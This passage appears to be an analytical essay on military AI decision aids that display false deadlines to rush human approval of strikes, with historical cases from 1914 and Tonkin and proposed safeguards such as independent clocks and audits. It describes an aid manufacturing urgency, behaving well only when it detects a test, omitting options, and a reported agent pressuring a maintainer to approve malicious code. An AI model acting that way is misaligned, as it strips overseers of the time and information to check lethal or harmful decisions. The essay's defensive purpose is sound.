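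The crisis of July 1914 is the best historical case for the third premise. Germany's war plan required it to defeat France before Russia could finish mobilising. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany sent it a 12-hour ultimatum the next day and declared war on 1 August. Railway timetables that staff officers had written years earlier made each hour seem important. Historians still argue over how far the timetables constrained the politicians, but the German army had chosen to have only one workable plan.

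Altmann and Sauer fear that automated forces could fire on each other before either government had decided anything, which could create a similar trap. Each government would still have to decide whether to treat the clash as an accident or a war, but it could make that decision more slowly than the machines fought.

Leaders can also rush decisions when nothing forces them to. On 4 August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported an attack by North Vietnamese boats. Captain John Herrick, the commander on the scene, soon doubted many of the radar and sonar contacts and suggested a "complete evaluation before any further action". President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes the same day, and within the week Congress had authorised him to use force in Vietnam. A historian at the National Security Agency later concluded that the attack had never happened. The strikes could have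 waited for an evaluation, because the destroyers were undamaged and the oil depot that American aircraft bombed was a fixed target.

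## Urgency asserted by the decision aid itself

The counter on the air operations officer's screen reads nine minutes. Software calculated that number from an estimate of when the missile launcher will leave, the time already spent on detection, and the aircraft's flight time. If the estimate is wrong, she may hurry for no reason.

A commander's deadline is real if the enemy or physics will take away the option to act, as when an enemy launcher's crew is packing up. It is institutional if her own side chose it, as the United States largely did for its opening strikes on Iran. It is false if none of these set it and it exists only on the screen.

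The three kinds of deadline differ in what happens once they pass. After a real deadline, the launcher has gone. After an institutional deadline, it may still be there, and a superior can extend the time. After a false deadline, the launcher is still there and no extension is needed, because she could have waited anyway.

### How software could come to overstate urgency

The simplest cause of false urgency is error. Suppose developers trained the software on data from launcher crews that stayed in place for 15 minutes, and the enemy's crews now stay for 40. Its countdowns will end 25 minutes early. They would end five minutes late if crews began leaving after ten minutes, so this kind of error doesn't consistently favour approval.

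Training can lead a decision aid to understate how much time officers have. Suppose a developer counts each approval as a success and adjusts the software to get more of them. Officers approve 95% of proposals when the counter shows four minutes and 80% when it shows nine, because the extra time lets them find faults. Versions of the software that show shorter times will score better, and the developer will keep them. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the software has no model of why officers approve.

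Chatbot developers have faced a milder form of the problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common, so training a model to earn thumbs-ups would have encouraged flattery. The developers used the thumbs-up signal only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers.

A misaligned aid, one that pursues an aim its users don't share, could overstate urgency to further that aim. If it had learned to maximise the number of launchers destroyed, human checks would hinder it, and it could prevent them by showing a countdown that was too short. Such an aid might also show an accurate countdown whenever it detected a test, which software with a simple error would not do.

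AI systems have put pressure on people outside the armed forces. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that popular companion apps often answered a user's goodbye with emotional pressure to stay. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) found that a model sometimes used manipulative tactics, a category that included false urgency, even when its instructions gave it only a hidden goal. *Incident Report* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a serious incident in which an agent tried to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

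The companion apps are the closest match to an aid trained on approvals, since most earn more when people stay longer. The agent's behaviour looks more like pressure applied to reach a goal. But AISI cautions that its test conditions partly enabled that behaviour, and that it cannot say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

There is no known military case of a decision aid inventing a deadline to win approval. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) mentions an American major general who said in 2025 that consulting ChatGPT helped him "make decisions at the right time", but it does not suggest that ChatGPT told him how long he had. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that the problem is rare, because a force that never checks the deadlines its decision aids give would not notice a false one.

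### A claim that removes the time to check it

A false counter doesn't need to be far out to matter. It changes what the officer can do only when:

displayed time < review time ≤ true decision time

Her check takes seven minutes and she has nine, so any counter that shows less than seven will stop her from checking. A counter that shows six is wrong by only three minutes and will attract less suspicion than one that shows 30 seconds. If the launcher were really leaving in five minutes, a false counter would make no difference, because she couldn't have finished the check anyway.

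She could check the deadline instead of the launcher, but that takes time too. Suppose the ground unit needs five minutes to find out whether the crew is preparing to move, and the screen shows four. If she believes the counter, she will think she has no time to test it and will feel forced to defer to it, even though only that belief is forcing her.

Acting on the deadline also makes it impossible to check. If she approves at once and the bomb hits the launcher, nobody learns whether the launcher would have stayed for another hour. The strike is recorded as a success for quick decisions, and she has a little more reason to trust the next counter.

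### What an urgent flag is worth

Suppose two decision aids each handle the same 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are truly urgent, meaning the target will be gone before anyone can check it. The first aid flags all 100 as urgent, plus 5% of the other 900. The second flags all 100, plus 50% of the other 900.

| | First aid | Second aid |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Other cases flagged | 45 | 450 |
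| All flags | 145 | 550 |
| Share of flags that are right | 69% | 18% |

For an aid that catches every urgent case, the last row comes from this formula, in which *b* is the share of cases that are truly urgent and *f* is the share of the others that the aid flags:

share of flags that are right = *b* ÷ (*b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

If one proposal in ten is wrong, whether flagged or not, an officer who obeys every flag from the first aid will approve four or five wrong proposals that she had time to check. With the second aid, she will approve 45 such proposals.

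She can't tell from a single alert which aid she has. Both show the same red counter and catch every real emergency, so a colleague who remembers the launcher that escaped will praise either one.

A high rate of urgent flags is an early sign that an aid may be overstating urgency. The first decision aid flags about 15% of proposals and the second flags 55%, which is suspicious if only about 10% of targets usually leave that quickly. But the rate could also rise because the enemy has started moving its launchers more often. Only a record of what happened after each deadline can show which explanation is right.

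That record can be short. Suppose auditors find out what happened in ten flagged cases chosen at random. The first aid would be right in at least five of them about 95% of the time, and the second about 2% of the time.

### The timetables of July 1914

Governments have acted on disputed deadlines before. In July 1914 every Russian preparation left Germany less time to defeat France before turning to Russia. On 28 July Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, wrote that the military situation was "becoming from day to day more unfavorable".

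The historian A. J. P. Taylor called the First World War a "war by timetable". Barbara Tuchman wrote that the heads of state tried to back away, but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward".

*New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) shows that historians dispute much of that account. Marc Trachtenberg doubts that military schedules overwhelmed diplomacy, partly because the continental powers had given little thought to what a settlement might contain. If he is right, a few more days might not have produced a settlement. He also stresses that Russia decided on 24 and 25 July to make far-reaching preparations and that Germany found out about them, so Moltke's warning had a real basis.

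Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's generals were eager to start the war, while its civilian leaders wanted to wait until Russia mobilised so that Germany would seem to be defending itself. In his account, the civilians accepted some military disadvantage to gain that delay. If so, they could wait when they saw a reason to. Dale Copeland also thinks Germany preferred a continental war to a limited one against Serbia, and he regards the exact order of the mobilisations as a distraction.

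Van Evera (1984) puts more weight on Europeans' growing but mistaken belief that attackers would win short, decisive wars. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large and increasing advantage. If defenders had the advantage, moving first was worth less than the generals thought.

Moltke's deadline may therefore have been partly real, because Russia was preparing, partly a result of the German army's choice of a plan that could not wait, and partly mistaken, because that plan rested on too much faith in attack. To judge how much each of these mattered, the chancellor would have had to rely largely on the general staff that wrote the plan. The officer is in a similar position if her only estimate of the deadline comes from the software whose proposal she is judging.

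The National Interest's *The Great War* calls Tuchman's interpretation of 1914 mistaken but says it was of considerable value during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Leaders can benefit from distrusting a military schedule even if schedules did not cause the First World War.

### A second clock

The best protection for the officer is a second estimate of the time left, from a source that the aid doesn't control. It has to be ready before she needs it, because an estimate that takes five minutes to obtain is no help when the aid's counter shows four minutes left.

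Some of the information she needs to check the counter is easy to get. If the software gives the aircraft's flight time as 11 minutes instead of five, her counter drops from nine minutes to three, but an air controller can correct the flight time in seconds. A screen that separately showed the launcher's expected stay, the time it had already spent there and the aircraft's flight time would let her see which figure to question.

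The launcher's departure time is harder to check because the enemy decides it. Intelligence staff could keep their own record of how long such launchers have stayed. If 45 of the last 50 stayed for at least 15 minutes after a sensor first spotted them, a counter that assumes ten minutes needs a specific reason, such as video of the crew folding up the equipment. An unusually short deadline may still be correct, and an enemy who learns about the record can start leaving sooner.

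A second estimate is useful only if it doesn't draw on the aid's own data. Officers exposed the false nuclear warning of 1979 by contacting the radar and satellite stations directly. In the incident that AISI investigated, a student spotted the malicious code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the agent's replies made him doubt himself until his own test confirmed that he was right.

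### What happens at zero

A headquarters also has to decide what happens if the counter reaches zero before anyone has answered. If silence counts as approval, an aid that shows a short enough counter can get any proposal approved. If the aircraft holds its fire instead, a false deadline has little effect, because the launcher is still there at zero and the officer can finish her check before deciding.

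When the deadline is real, waiting means losing the target. Suppose a wrong strike does five times as much harm as a correct one does good, one flagged proposal in ten is wrong, and her check catches every error without rejecting any correct proposal. She can approve every flagged proposal unchecked, or she can always wait, lose the urgent targets and check the rest.

| Value in units of one correct strike | First aid | Second aid |
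|---|---|---|
| Approve every flagged proposal | 58 | 220 |
| Wait and check what remains | 41 | 405 |

Approving is the better choice for her with the first aid, because most of its flags are right and waiting loses 100 targets, but waiting is much better with the second. If a wrong strike does 20 times as much harm as a correct one does good, waiting is better with both. The right default therefore depends on the aid's record and the stakes, and a headquarters without that record should probably default to waiting.

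This default does not suit every mission. If a ship's crew lets the time run out, a missile may hit the ship, so the captain has to choose beforehand what the system will do. An independent clock matters more in this case, and the radar track provides a good one because it shows how far away the missile is and how fast it is approaching.

### Auditing the deadlines

After a launcher is destroyed, auditors can't tell when it would have left, so they learn most from the cases in which nobody fired. Those cases are not a random sample, because officers are more likely to hold back when a proposal looks doubtful. A headquarters could reduce this bias by randomly choosing some low-priority targets to watch by drone past the deadline instead of attacking, although a few of them would escape.

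Auditors can also run the software on recordings of launchers whose departure times they already know. This is cheap and lets no targets escape, but a misaligned aid could recognise the recordings as a test and hide its misbehaviour. Live checks are harder for an aid to recognise, especially if the watching drone reports directly to the auditors rather than through the aid.

The audit is easier if the software gives its deadlines as probabilities. "Nine minutes left" could mean that the launcher will probably leave by then or that it might. If the software gives 50 launchers an 80% chance of leaving within nine minutes, about 40 should leave in that time. If only 15 do, the deadlines are far too short.

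The pattern of false deadlines may also be a clue to their cause. An ordinary timing error should affect sound and unsound proposals alike. Suppose one proposal in ten is wrong, but four in ten false deadlines are attached to wrong proposals. The aid is then more likely to cut time where a check would lead to a rejection. It could do this because it was rewarded for approvals or because it has a misaligned aim. Auditors should first rule out a blurred image, which could produce the same pattern by leading the software to misjudge both what the vehicle was and when it would leave.

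How the developer uses the results also matters. Training the aid to give accurate deadlines is safer than training it to win approvals. But if auditors can follow up only on targets near a road, the aid may learn to give accurate deadlines only for those targets.

### Easier routes to influence

A sceptic could reply that a misaligned aid would have little reason to invent deadlines, because anyone who keeps watching can find out that a deadline was false. Omitting an option is safer for the aid. If the software leaves out the choice to keep the convoy in port for two days, the fleet commander sees only two routes and has no claim to check. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes subtler forms of influence like this, including output that shapes what people take to be true, relevant or credible, and wording that steers them toward particular choices.

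Open pressure can also backfire. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of scam emails written by AI, 52% of people's comments on urgency were favourable to the message and 48% were unfavourable. Some readers thought a deadline made an email more realistic, while others took it as a warning. De Freitas and colleagues found that coercive or needy messages drew the strongest backlash from users. Akbulut and colleagues found that using more manipulative tactics did not reliably make a model more persuasive, and false urgency was not among the three tactics it used most.

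These findings apply only partly to a headquarters. It is odd for a stranger to email and demand an answer within the hour, but an officer who handles fleeting targets sees short deadlines all day, and many of them are real, so she has less reason to treat one as a warning sign.

The sceptic's argument also assumes an aid that chooses the best way to influence people, whereas training on approvals strengthens whatever happened to come before an approval. If short counters came before approvals, the training will produce short counters, even where leaving out an option would have been harder to detect.

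False urgency can also make the decision aid's other kinds of influence harder to notice. Given two days, the fleet commander might ask why nobody had suggested waiting in port. If the screen shows that she has ten minutes, she will probably pick one of the two routes. The safeguards on deadlines would restore the two days, but she would still have to think of the question herself or have an officer who had drawn up the options without the software.
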